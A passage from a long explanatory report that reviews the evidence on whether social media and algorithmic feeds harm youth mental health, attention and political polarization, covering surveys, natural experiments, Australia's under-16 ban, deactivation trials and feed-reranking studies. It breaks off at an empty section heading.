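An hour on social media might also be spent messaging a cousin or watching recommended videos. The closest survey evidence on ranking comes from Latin America, where Helliwell and colleagues report a clear positive link with happiness for platforms people use to keep in touch. For platforms that run on algorithmic feeds, the link tended to be negative at high rates of use. This comparison bears more directly on ranking than total time on social media does, but lonely people may watch more videos because they have fewer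 friends to message.

### Which came first

Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones, so heavy use may be partly a symptom of depression. In longitudinal studies, researchers survey the same people repeatedly and can check whether heavy use predicts a later worsening of mood, or whether low mood predicts a later increase in use.

Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 US adolescents aged 12 to 15 in which heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. They also cite work on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) cohort, a large group of US children. In that cohort, one team found that increases in social media use predicted later increases in depression, and another found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. These results count against the psychologist Candice Odgers's view, published in *Nature*, that depression leads to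 phone use but not the reverse. Haidt and Rausch argue that the three studies she cited don't support it.

Other long studies had different results. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, cites an eight-year study that found no link between time on social media and feelings of sadness, and research in which depression predicted later media use better than media use predicted depression. The committee also explains that social media use can come before depression without causing it. For example, learning that her parents are divorcing may lead a teenager to turn to social media for comfort that evening and also cause her to become depressed months later.

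The committee concluded that the published research was not enough to show that social media had changed the health of adolescents as a population. It thought that the platforms could both harm and benefit teenagers, and it did not conclude that they were safe. Zuckerberg cited the report to the US Senate in his company's defence, but this overstated the committee's finding, because it had not found evidence that social media had no effect.

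Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial and decide whether harm is more likely than not. They think an unnecessary restriction would do little damage, because children would only have to wait until 16 for an account, while wrongly concluding that social media is safe could leave millions of them ill. Much of the disagreement is about which standard to apply, and more data won't resolve that. Waiting would also have drawbacks. In a survey they cite, 74% of US teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported.

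### Explaining the rise itself

Even if heavy use does harm teenagers, other things may have caused most of the rise since 2010. Some of the rise may also reflect changes in diagnosis and reporting. If doctors used to recognize half of all depressed teenagers and now recognize three quarters, recorded cases go up by 50% although nobody feels any worse. Anonymous questionnaires don't depend on diagnosis, but teenagers may have become more willing to admit to low mood. Deaths by suicide depend much less on diagnosis or on what teenagers will admit, which is why Twenge's inclusion of them matters. But they are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to use them to study the effects of a change in an app.

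Comparing countries helps a little, because social media spread almost everywhere. According to Helliwell and colleagues, young people's ratings of their own lives have fallen since 2006–2010 in only two of ten world regions: Western Europe, and the group of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the other eight, which hold about 90% of the world's population, young people's ratings have risen, either in absolute terms or relative to those of older people. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly universal fall in PISA. But the two series cover different ages and years, so a drop among 15-year-olds between 2015 and 2018 could disappear in a longer comparison of everyone under 25.

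Young people in heavy-using Latin American countries report high well-being, which suggests that social media alone does not explain the decline elsewhere. The editors conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries but does not fully account for the fall in any region. A sense of belonging at school seems to matter more. Across the 47 countries in PISA, the gap in life satisfaction between pupils with low and high belonging is six times the gap between those with low and high social media use. The link with belonging is also a correlation, and unhappiness may itself make pupils feel out of place.

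### Attention

Researchers measure attention in several ways, and the results may not agree. They ask parents whether a child is "easily distracted", ask teenagers whether they find it hard to concentrate, give tests of memory and self-control, and count symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They also message people several times a day to ask what they are doing and how distracted they are.

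The National Academies committee describes a study that used this last method with seventh and eighth graders for 21 days. The students reported more distraction when they used social media, although their average level of distraction was low. This shows at most a momentary effect. A phone can interrupt someone's homework without making them worse at concentrating the next morning, and the serious worry about feeds is that they cause lasting change.

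As evidence of lasting problems, the committee cites longitudinal studies from 2010 and 2012 in which the amount of screen media children used predicted later ADHD symptoms. The influence probably ran both ways, since restless children may also seek out screens. One meta-analysis linked "media multitasking", such as checking a feed during homework, to mind-wandering, impulsiveness and poorer memory, with effects of 0.16 to 0.22 on a scale close to a correlation. These effects are small, but larger than the average links with well-being in Orben's table. A 2023 UK study found that time on social media predicted concentration problems in girls, although it was not an influential predictor of their other mental health problems.

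Most of this work concerns screens in general or social media before short videos became dominant. A child who joined TikTok at ten in its first year is only now 20. Researchers have had barely enough time to follow anyone through an entire adolescence with short-video feeds available.

Attention also lacks a long baseline. Researchers can use Monitoring the Future to compare teenagers' hopelessness in 2016 with levels decades earlier, but no comparable survey has given the same attention test to a national sample every year. The Millennium Cohort Study includes questions about concentration, but it follows one group of children born around the same time, so it can't show whether 14-year-olds in 2015 concentrated worse than those in 1995. Counts of ADHD diagnoses go back further, but they change with medical practice.

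A parent who calls a child easily distracted is probably comparing the child with classmates, so if every child's attention declined by the same amount, parents' ratings might not change at all. Experienced teachers can compare classes across decades, and in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, Haidt and Rausch count their reports of worsening attention as evidence. But teachers may misremember a class from twenty years ago, and the news stories everyone hears may influence their judgment. Surveys can't yet show whether attention has declined across the population, let alone how much feeds contributed.

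### Polarization

Political scientists have a baseline from before recommender systems, which attention researchers lack. In 1960 about 5% of American partisans said they would be displeased if their child married outside their party. By 2010 nearly half of Republicans and over 30% of Democrats said they would be unhappy about it, though the question's wording had changed. The share of voters who chose the same party for president and the House of Representatives also rose, from 71% in 1972 to 90% in 2012.

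Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, asked whether polarization had risen most among the people who were online most. They took nine measures of polarization from a long-running US election survey, divided each by its national value in 1996 and averaged the results. By 2012 the average had risen by 0.18, or 18% of the 1996 level. It rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among those aged 18 to 39. Yet about 80% of the younger group used social media in 2012, compared with less than 20% of the older group.

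If social media polarized only its own users, and all of them equally, polarization should have risen at least four times as much in the younger group as in the older one. It rose much less. The index had also grown almost as fast in the decades before the internet. In a later version with data up to 2016, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), the three economists estimated that the internet explained only a small share of the recent growth.

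The difference between age groups is less certain for affective polarization alone. This measure adds the average thermometer gap among Democrats to the average gap among Republicans. It grew by 15.0 degrees for the oldest group and 4.8 for the youngest, but the standard error of that difference (how much it might vary by chance) is as large as the difference itself. Other measures, such as how consistently people's opinions on separate issues fall on the same side, give stronger evidence of a difference between age groups.

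Matthew Gentzkow, one of the three, set out the main replies himself in *Is Social Media to Blame?*. Social media may polarize the young while something else polarizes the old. Young people may pass their hostility on to older relatives. Television producers may pick up material from social media and show it to people who have never had an account. None of these is far-fetched, and the second and third are forms of spillover, the influence of one person's treatment on people in the comparison group. With enough spillover, a comparison between age groups would be a poor measure of the total effect. Gentzkow still thinks that, on balance, the evidence points to a smaller role for social media than popular discussion implies. His data end before Facebook's 2018 ranking change, so they can't be evidence about its effects.

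Studies of individuals more often find a link between digital media use and polarization. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that most articles tied heavier use to more polarization, and that studies designed to isolate causes mostly agreed in established democracies. Results varied by country in comparisons across political systems, so the American figures may not apply elsewhere. The effects can be very small. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compared the same people at different times and reports that affective polarization was 0.03 SD higher with Twitter use, with a plausible range of zero to 0.06. Some of that difference may arise because people open Twitter when politics has already made them angry.

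The findings of Boxell and colleagues are compatible with feeds making people slightly more hostile while most of the long rise in hostility had other causes. The American thermometer gap grew by about 6 degrees per party between 1996 and 2012, and the re-ordered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed it by about 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different people and years, but an effect of 0.03 SD does not seem trivial next to the historical change.

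### What correlation can and cannot settle

| Outcome | Exposure spread | First serious claim | Main survey estimate or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth mental health | About 2012, with smartphones | 2017 (Twenge) | 2026 (Helliwell and colleagues) |
| Attention | About 2012; short video after 2016 | 2010, for screen media in general | 2023 (National Academies) |
| Polarization | 2005 to 2012 for social media | 2001 (Cass Sunstein, on the internet) | 2017 (Boxell and colleagues) |

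In two of the three rows, someone had warned of harm before social media reached most people. Suspecting harm was easy, and identifying the cause took most of the time. Some of the evidence was also out of date when it arrived. The Columbian's *Teens' social media focus of report* points out that by the end of a long study of one app, its subjects may have moved to another that didn't exist when the study began.

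Correlations can rule out simple explanations. The age pattern, for example, makes it hard to believe that Americans became polarized mainly through their own use of social media. Correlations can also show researchers where to look. Girls in Western Europe who use social media heavily are a much better target for further research than "young people" in general. A survey that repeats the same questions for decades can show when a change happened, which a short experiment cannot.

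A correlation near zero, however, doesn't prove that a product is harmless. Suppose most of a class moves its social life onto an app. Pupils without an account may then be lonely too, so comparing users with non-users in that class would show little difference, though everyone may be worse off. Helliwell and colleagues include a study of 30 European countries that found a similar pattern. Internet use was associated with better well-being where few of a person's peers used social media, and with worse well-being where many did. An ordinary correlation in the same data showed no clear harm, but the estimate became negative when the researchers used differences in local internet speed to isolate the effect of use. This method could mislead if places with fast connections also differ in other ways that affect well-being.

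Expert reviews have not pooled the evidence well enough to settle the matter either. Another chapter in the volume compares three prominent reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports reached different conclusions, and fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped. Some of the public disagreement between experts may therefore come from reading different studies rather than from judging the same studies differently.

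Surveys do not show what would have happened to the same people with less social media or a different feed. Finding out requires cases where something other than a person's own mood or habits determined who used the service, such as Facebook's gradual rollout across US colleges or trials that pay people to deactivate their accounts.

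## Studies of people who gain or lose access to social media

### Facebook's launch across US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other US colleges in batches until September 2006, when it opened to the public. Students needed an email address from a participating college, so when they could join depended on where they studied, not on how they felt. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) treated this rollout as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health*.

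Braghieri, Levy and Makarin worked out when Facebook launched at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the colleges that had access. They matched these dates to more than 430,000 answers to a health survey that colleges gave their students between 2000 and 2008. For privacy reasons, the survey's owner disclosed only the semester of each launch, which sorted the colleges into four groups. They used difference-in-differences to compare the change in answers at colleges that had just gained Facebook with the change at colleges whose access had stayed the same.

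To avoid picking convenient outcomes, the researchers used every survey question about recent mental health. The questions covered hopelessness, exhaustion, anxiety, eating disorders, suicide attempts, therapy, medication and diagnoses of depression. They put the answers on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the average so that its standard deviation was 1 before Facebook arrived. A higher score meant worse mental health.

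The launch raised this index by 0.085 SD, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years they could observe. It was larger for students who lived off campus or came from poorer families, which fits the idea that Facebook made people compare their social lives unfavourably with others'.

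The survey did not ask who had a Facebook account, so the estimate describes the effect on a whole college, including the few students who never joined. About 85% of students at colleges with access had an account. Most other studies in this field can't measure the effect on a whole group.

The result depends on this method's usual assumption, that mental health at early and late colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this because Facebook started with elite universities and reached community colleges last. Students at the first colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health than students at the last, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook.

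Suppose, for example, that 20% of students at elite universities and 10% at community colleges are depressed, and a recession then raises both figures by a fifth, to 24% and 12%. Depression has risen by 4 percentage points at the elite universities and 2 at the community colleges. If only the elite universities gained Facebook in the same period, difference-in-differences would attribute the extra 2 points to Facebook, even though the recession caused the whole increase.

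When Braghieri and colleagues left out the first group, the estimate fell to 0.059 and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they left out only the last group. They replied to Eckles that the first group had the longest exposure, so leaving it out could make the effect look too small. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that mental health at Harvard and a community college would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

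Their better defence is that the groups showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had Facebook for different numbers of semesters. This comparison doesn't need the assumption about colleges. The study is still good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, but the 0.085 figure could easily be off by half.

The study is much weaker evidence about recommender systems. The site that students joined in 2004 and 2005 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed, so nothing ranked posts by predicted engagement. The result also came eighteen years after the launch began at Harvard in 2004. The last survey answers date from spring 2008, and researchers published their careful estimate in a journal in November 2022, when the product they had studied no longer existed.

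### Australia's age limit

Australia has since created a natural experiment in the opposite direction. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. In January, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that companies had removed access to 4.7 million accounts within days (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, 2026). But a child who loses an account can open another, use a sibling's or watch videos without logging in.

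The regulator is also running the main evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each just before the law took effect, and surveyed some of them again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results for 803 children aged 10 to 15.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
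|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change detectably. About two thirds of the children said the law had not affected them, 20% said it had affected them negatively and 12% positively. The most common reason for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked the child to confirm their age. Children also reported using messaging apps and online games more often than before.

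Independent researchers found much the same. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). The News' *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* quotes the team as reporting "insufficient evidence" of any substantial early effect on use.

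That reflects the limits of the evidence as much as the law itself. If the ages were evenly spread, only about 80 of the 408 would have been within six months of their sixteenth birthday, which is very few for a comparison at that boundary. A 15-year-old who loses an account may also have 16-year-old friends who keep theirs.

To find out why so few teenagers stopped using social media, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 for *Why Bans Fail*. About 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Teenagers said they would stop only after roughly two thirds of their peers had. They also saw those who complied as less popular, so the institute expects compliance to fall.

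A survey taken just before the law came close to predicting this. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, asked 365 adolescents about their plans, and only 25% of those who used social media intended to give it up completely. There was no clear link between symptoms of anxiety or depression and intending to stop. If there was also no clear link between symptoms and actually stopping, later comparisons between those who stopped and those who carried on will be somewhat easier to interpret, although people who obey a rule differ from people who ignore it in many other ways.

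### What low compliance does to the estimates

Low compliance makes the well-being results almost uninformative. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. If giving up social media improved each of those children's well-being by 0.2 SD, a large effect in this field, the average across all children would improve by less than 0.01 SD (0.044 × 0.2).

A survey of 803 children can't detect that. If the correlation between children's scores in the two surveys is 0.7, the average would have to move by about 0.07 SD to pass eSafety's strict significance threshold. If all the improvement came from the 4.4% who stopped, each would need to improve by about 1.6 SD. Even if it came from everyone in the 10.3-point fall in account holding, each would need to improve by about 0.7 SD. The finding that well-being was unchanged therefore shows that the law had produced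 no large benefit or harm across the population by April, but it is almost no evidence about whether social media harms children.

The regulator's comparison also has no control group, and better enforcement won't fix that, because the law applied to all Australian children under 16 at once. The first survey came at the end of the school year and the second during term, which is probably why children reported doing more homework in the second. Their mood could follow the school calendar too. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American teenagers at the same time as Australian ones, which gives them an outside comparison, though the two groups may differ for many reasons besides the law.

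The evaluation plan includes further surveys at 6, 12 and 24 months, data from tracked smartphones, and official records. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* is the protocol for a separate four-wave study that also measures cognition, which earlier research on social media has mostly neglected. In late October 2026, EconoTimes was still reporting the three-month figures in *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Courts were due to hear challenges to the law in November.

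Children who were ten when the law began are the ones who could eventually show how growing up without an account affects people. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes following its participants for a little over two years. Those children will be twelve or thirteen when the follow-up ends, and they won't turn 16 until about 2031.

### Paying people to stay off

Researchers can avoid the compliance problem by paying people to leave a platform and checking that they do. In the best-known trial, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* reported the results in 2020, but a draft was public by January 2019. This design therefore produced evidence in about three months, compared with eighteen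 years for the college launch.

Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 SD. They knew less about the news. Their policy opinions became less polarized, by 0.16 SD, but affective polarization did not change significantly. Many continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped.

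The team repeated the experiment on a larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the rest for just the first week, so the experiment compared five more weeks off the platform with five weeks back on it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) that leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. They found no significant effect on turnout, affective polarization or issue polarization.

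This doesn't contradict the 0.03 SD reduction in affective polarization that Stray and colleagues obtained by re-ordering feeds. Even if the researchers had split the 19,857 Facebook users into two equal groups, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Adjusting for the same people's earlier answers would make the comparison somewhat more sensitive. Leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts and local groups, not just the ranking, so its effect on polarization may differ from that of a better feed.

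The results on mood took longer to appear. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, from the same experiments, came out in 2025, more than four years after participants answered the survey questions. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but these subgroup results need further testing.

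None of these trials measured attention with a test, but Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues did in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). They asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on the phone for two weeks. People could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group had the block for the first two weeks while the other served as a comparison, and then the second group had it for the next two.

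Castelo and colleagues measured sustained attention with a task in which photographs of places fade into one another. People press a key when they see a city and hold back when they see a mountain, which happens rarely. Scores improved during the block by about as much as they normally decline over ten years of ageing. Mental health and well-being also improved. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to more time spent exercising, outdoors and with other people.

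They also reported that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but 87.5% would do so by chance if each outcome were equally likely to improve or worsen and the three were independent. The comparison between the groups is much better evidence. Many participants did not keep the block on for the full two weeks, which probably reduced the average effect.

This is the most direct evidence so far that constant internet access reduces adults' attention while they have it. It doesn't isolate the effect of feeds, because the app also blocked email, games, news and maps. Attention improved within two weeks, which suggests that at least part of the loss is temporary. The participants were adults who grew up before TikTok, so the experiment can't show how years of watching short videos affect children.

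### What quitting for a few weeks leaves out

In all of these trials, researchers took access away from people who had used the technology for years. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that this makes the trials a poor test of the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. He imagines a trial that would test the claim properly and lists how the real ones differ from it.

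Quitting social media may not undo the effects of joining it, which is the hysteresis problem again. In Felton's invented example, social media has given Alice a habit of comparing herself with others, and the habit may well last through three weeks offline. A trial in which people join social media for the first time would avoid this problem, but most teenagers in the United States and Britain have already started using it before they are 13.

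Most trials also last between one and three weeks, while the concern is about years of use. Felton says that a longer break could have a larger or a smaller effect. Alice might slowly lose her habit, or she might enjoy the novelty of being offline for a month and then feel much as she did before. Most participants are adults, although the dispute is mainly about adolescents.

Felton considers scale the most important difference. When one teenager quits, her classmates keep using social media. They may still show posts to her on their phones, arrange parties online without her and pass on their own low mood, while schools and clubs still assume that everyone has an account. A trial that removes one person at a time leaves all of this in place for both groups, so comparing them doesn't measure its effects.

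The Australian results give some direct support to this. ECONtribute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a policy brief on Bursztyn's survey, reports that teenagers who complied with the law found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored. This is partly because they left while everyone else stayed. These problems should shrink if their friends left too, so a trial of people who quit alone would understate how much a whole class could gain by quitting together.

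### Whether small effects are reassuring

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from effects of 0.04 to 0.09 SD. Some, including Candice Odgers, find them reassuring. They argue that if social media were the main cause of a steep rise in depression, people who gave it up should feel much better, but they feel only slightly better. Others think the trials greatly underestimate the harm, for the reasons Felton gives.

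Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with severe depression in the past year by 2.96 percentage points. That share rose by about 12.15 points between 2000 and 2019, so an effect that looks tiny in standard deviations would account for 24% of the rise. This calculation assumes that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed the same after 2005 and that harm doesn't build up over time, although the study's own results suggest that it may. Even taken at face value, the calculation leaves about three quarters of the rise to other causes, which supports critics who deny that social media explains most of the trend. It doesn't support the view that social media's contribution is negligible.

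The claim that trials underestimate the harm can also be roughly checked. Suppose using social media yourself worsens your score by *a*, and having all your peers use it worsens your score by a further *b*, whether or not you use it. A trial in which individuals quit measures only *a*, while a study of a launch at a college where 85% of students join measures 0.85*a* + 0.85*b*.

Braghieri and colleagues report that, on similar questions about depression, the college launch had an effect of 0.07 SD and the 2018 deactivation trial an effect of 0.09 SD. If a is 0.09, then b is 0.07/0.85 − 0.09, or about −0.01. This comparison gives no sign of a large extra harm from peers' use. Braghieri and colleagues note that it fits the view that most of the damage came from people's own use.

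This is still only one comparison, between college students in 2005 and Facebook users in 2018 who were much older on average. Given the statistical error in the two figures, the peer effect could be several hundredths of an SD in either direction. Peer effects may also have grown since teenagers began organizing most of their social lives through their phones. But anyone who claims that the collective harm is many times the individual harm has to explain why the best available study of a whole community found an effect no larger than the trials did.

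The harm at colleges increased with each semester of exposure, so a few weeks of use or abstinence probably capture less than the full effect. The deactivation trials don't show much about the effect of duration, since four weeks off Facebook in 2018 and five extra weeks in 2020 are nearly the same length.

Some features of the trials could also make the harm look too large. Participants know they have quit and may expect to feel better, and the payment might cheer them up. Braghieri and colleagues add that the 2018 trial concentrated on people who would accept $102 to leave Facebook for a month. Those who would have asked for more, perhaps because they depended on it for company, might have become lonelier if they had quit.

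The trials are therefore good evidence that the average adult who quits for a month will feel slightly better, and that large immediate benefits are too rare to raise the average much. They are poor evidence about how five years of social media affects a thirteen-year-old whose whole class uses it. They more likely than not underestimate that effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

### A trial of whole year groups

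To solve this, Felton proposes randomizing groups of people who know each other. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge, whose survey analysis found such small correlations, is leading such a trial with colleagues in Bradford, in northern England. They plan to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from ten schools and assign whole year groups at random. In some year groups, an app on pupils' phones will limit social media to an hour a day and block it overnight. In the others, the app will only record use. The team planned to start the six-week main trial in autumn 2026 and publish the first results in 2027.

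Pupils in the restricted groups should miss less by being offline, because most friends are in the same year group. The trial also studies adolescents, and the app makes compliance easier to check than in Australia. But the trial will last only six weeks, and most of the pupils have used social media for years.

Randomizing groups also makes a trial less precise, because pupils in the same year group share teachers, friends and local events, so their answers resemble one another. Suppose 4,000 pupils are in 30 year groups and 2% of the variation in mood lies between the groups. The trial is then about as precise as one that randomized 1,100 unconnected pupils, and by the usual formula it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.17 SD or larger. Adjusting for pupils' earlier answers would help, but if the true effect is close to the 0.06 SD from the adult trials, the result may well be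 inconclusive.

A clear result would also not show which part of social media was responsible. A one-hour limit reduces both messages from friends and videos that an algorithm chose, so a company that wanted to correct its ranking formula could not tell from the trial which weights to change.

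## Experiments that change what the feed shows

To study ranking by itself, researchers leave people on the platform and change only which posts they see, or in what order. In some experiments the company makes the change, and in others participants install a browser extension that re-orders their feed. The experiments that Meta ran with academics found no effect on political attitudes, while later independent ones found small effects, and researchers disagree about why the results differ.

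### Meta's experiments in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics. The six-week deactivation trial was part of this project. The academics took no money from Meta. They preregistered their plans, publishing them before they had the data. They had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block any of the results.

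In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) described a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, which removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. The science news service Scimex reported that removing these posts cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and left people knowing less about the news. Polarization did not change significantly.

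Another experiment tested the idea of the echo chamber, where people hear mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common this was. Facebook's software estimated each user's political leaning, and the team scored pages and groups by the average leaning of their audiences. The median American user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

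The researchers then pushed all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants. Posts from those sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these participants saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight.

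The change to the feed was smaller than it sounds. The average participant in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the average treated participant saw 92 like-minded posts. Only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook was political, so the treatment may have removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, or by about 1.2 a day. Treated participants also compensated a little, because they were more likely than the comparison group to comment on or share the like-minded posts they did see.

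*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a 2025 working paper from the same project, reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political advertisements for six weeks before the election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on their polarization, knowledge or turnout.

Small effects over a few weeks can be compatible with a large contribution over many years. Tom Cunningham argued this in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, where he compared effects of less than 0.03 SD after about six weeks with nationwide growth in polarization of 1.1 SD. If feeds had caused all of that growth at a steady pace over twelve years, six weeks would account for about 0.01 SD (1.1/12 × 6/52). Nyhan and colleagues would have missed an effect of that size, since they give 0.019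 SD as the smallest effect on affective polarization that their study could detect. Cunningham nevertheless doubts, for other reasons, that social media contributed much.

This calculation assumes that the effect builds up slowly. A later experiment on X suggests that hostile posts change people's feelings within days, in which case six weeks is long enough to see the effect.

### A comparison feed that changed during the study

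The chronological-feed experiment compared the new feed with Facebook's usual ranking, but Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that ranking around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

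Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The ranked feed may have compared well partly because Meta had temporarily reduced the untrustworthy content in it, so the result may not show that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. Using a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of those views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021.

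Without the drop, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content might have been roughly 32% smaller than the chronological feed's, instead of 41% smaller. If the 24% cut had applied throughout the experiment, the difference without it would have been about 22% (1 − 0.59/0.76). But the drop began only on election day and covered a little over half of the experiment, which puts the estimate at about 32%.

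Even this is uncertain, because Bagchi and colleagues used a different definition of untrustworthy sources, a wave of election rumours may have distorted their estimate, and Meta has not published the exact timing of most of the 63 changes.

The dispute is mostly about what people saw. Nobody has shown that the usual ranking would have changed anyone's attitudes. But for about half of the study, the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an emergency version of Facebook rather than the version people had used in 2018 or 2019. The like-minded experiment ran on the same dates. The temporary ranking presumably reached both of its groups, so the comparison between them was still fair, although their feeds were unusual.

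Preregistration committed the academics to a plan, but it didn't prevent this problem because Meta had no obligation to announce what it changed during the study.

### Hostile posts on X

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. According to Stray and colleagues, users felt angry or sad when viewing the political tweets that the platform recommended to them. This is evidence about how people feel while reading, but testing whether such posts change anyone's politics afterwards requires changing how many of them people see.

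*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on changing what the feed shows, run with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A large language model checked the political posts in each participant's feed for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

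The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feed for the first three. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group of participants and added extra hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds stayed in X's order.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect might be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimate. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects in two separate groups, which would be an odd coincidence if the posts made no difference.

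People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness out of 100 when they answered questions inside the feed. The survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions, so this effect was probably brief. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

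The number of posts removed probably explains much of the difference between this result and Meta's. Piccardi's participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 10.6% of them hostile before the treatment began. Cutting exposure by 91% removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day, compared with about one uncivil post a day in the like-minded experiment on Facebook. The studies define "hostile" and "uncivil" differently, but the gap is large. The researchers had also screened out people who saw very little politics. About a third of the posts in participants' feeds were political, far more than on Facebook.

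### Switching X's algorithm on and off

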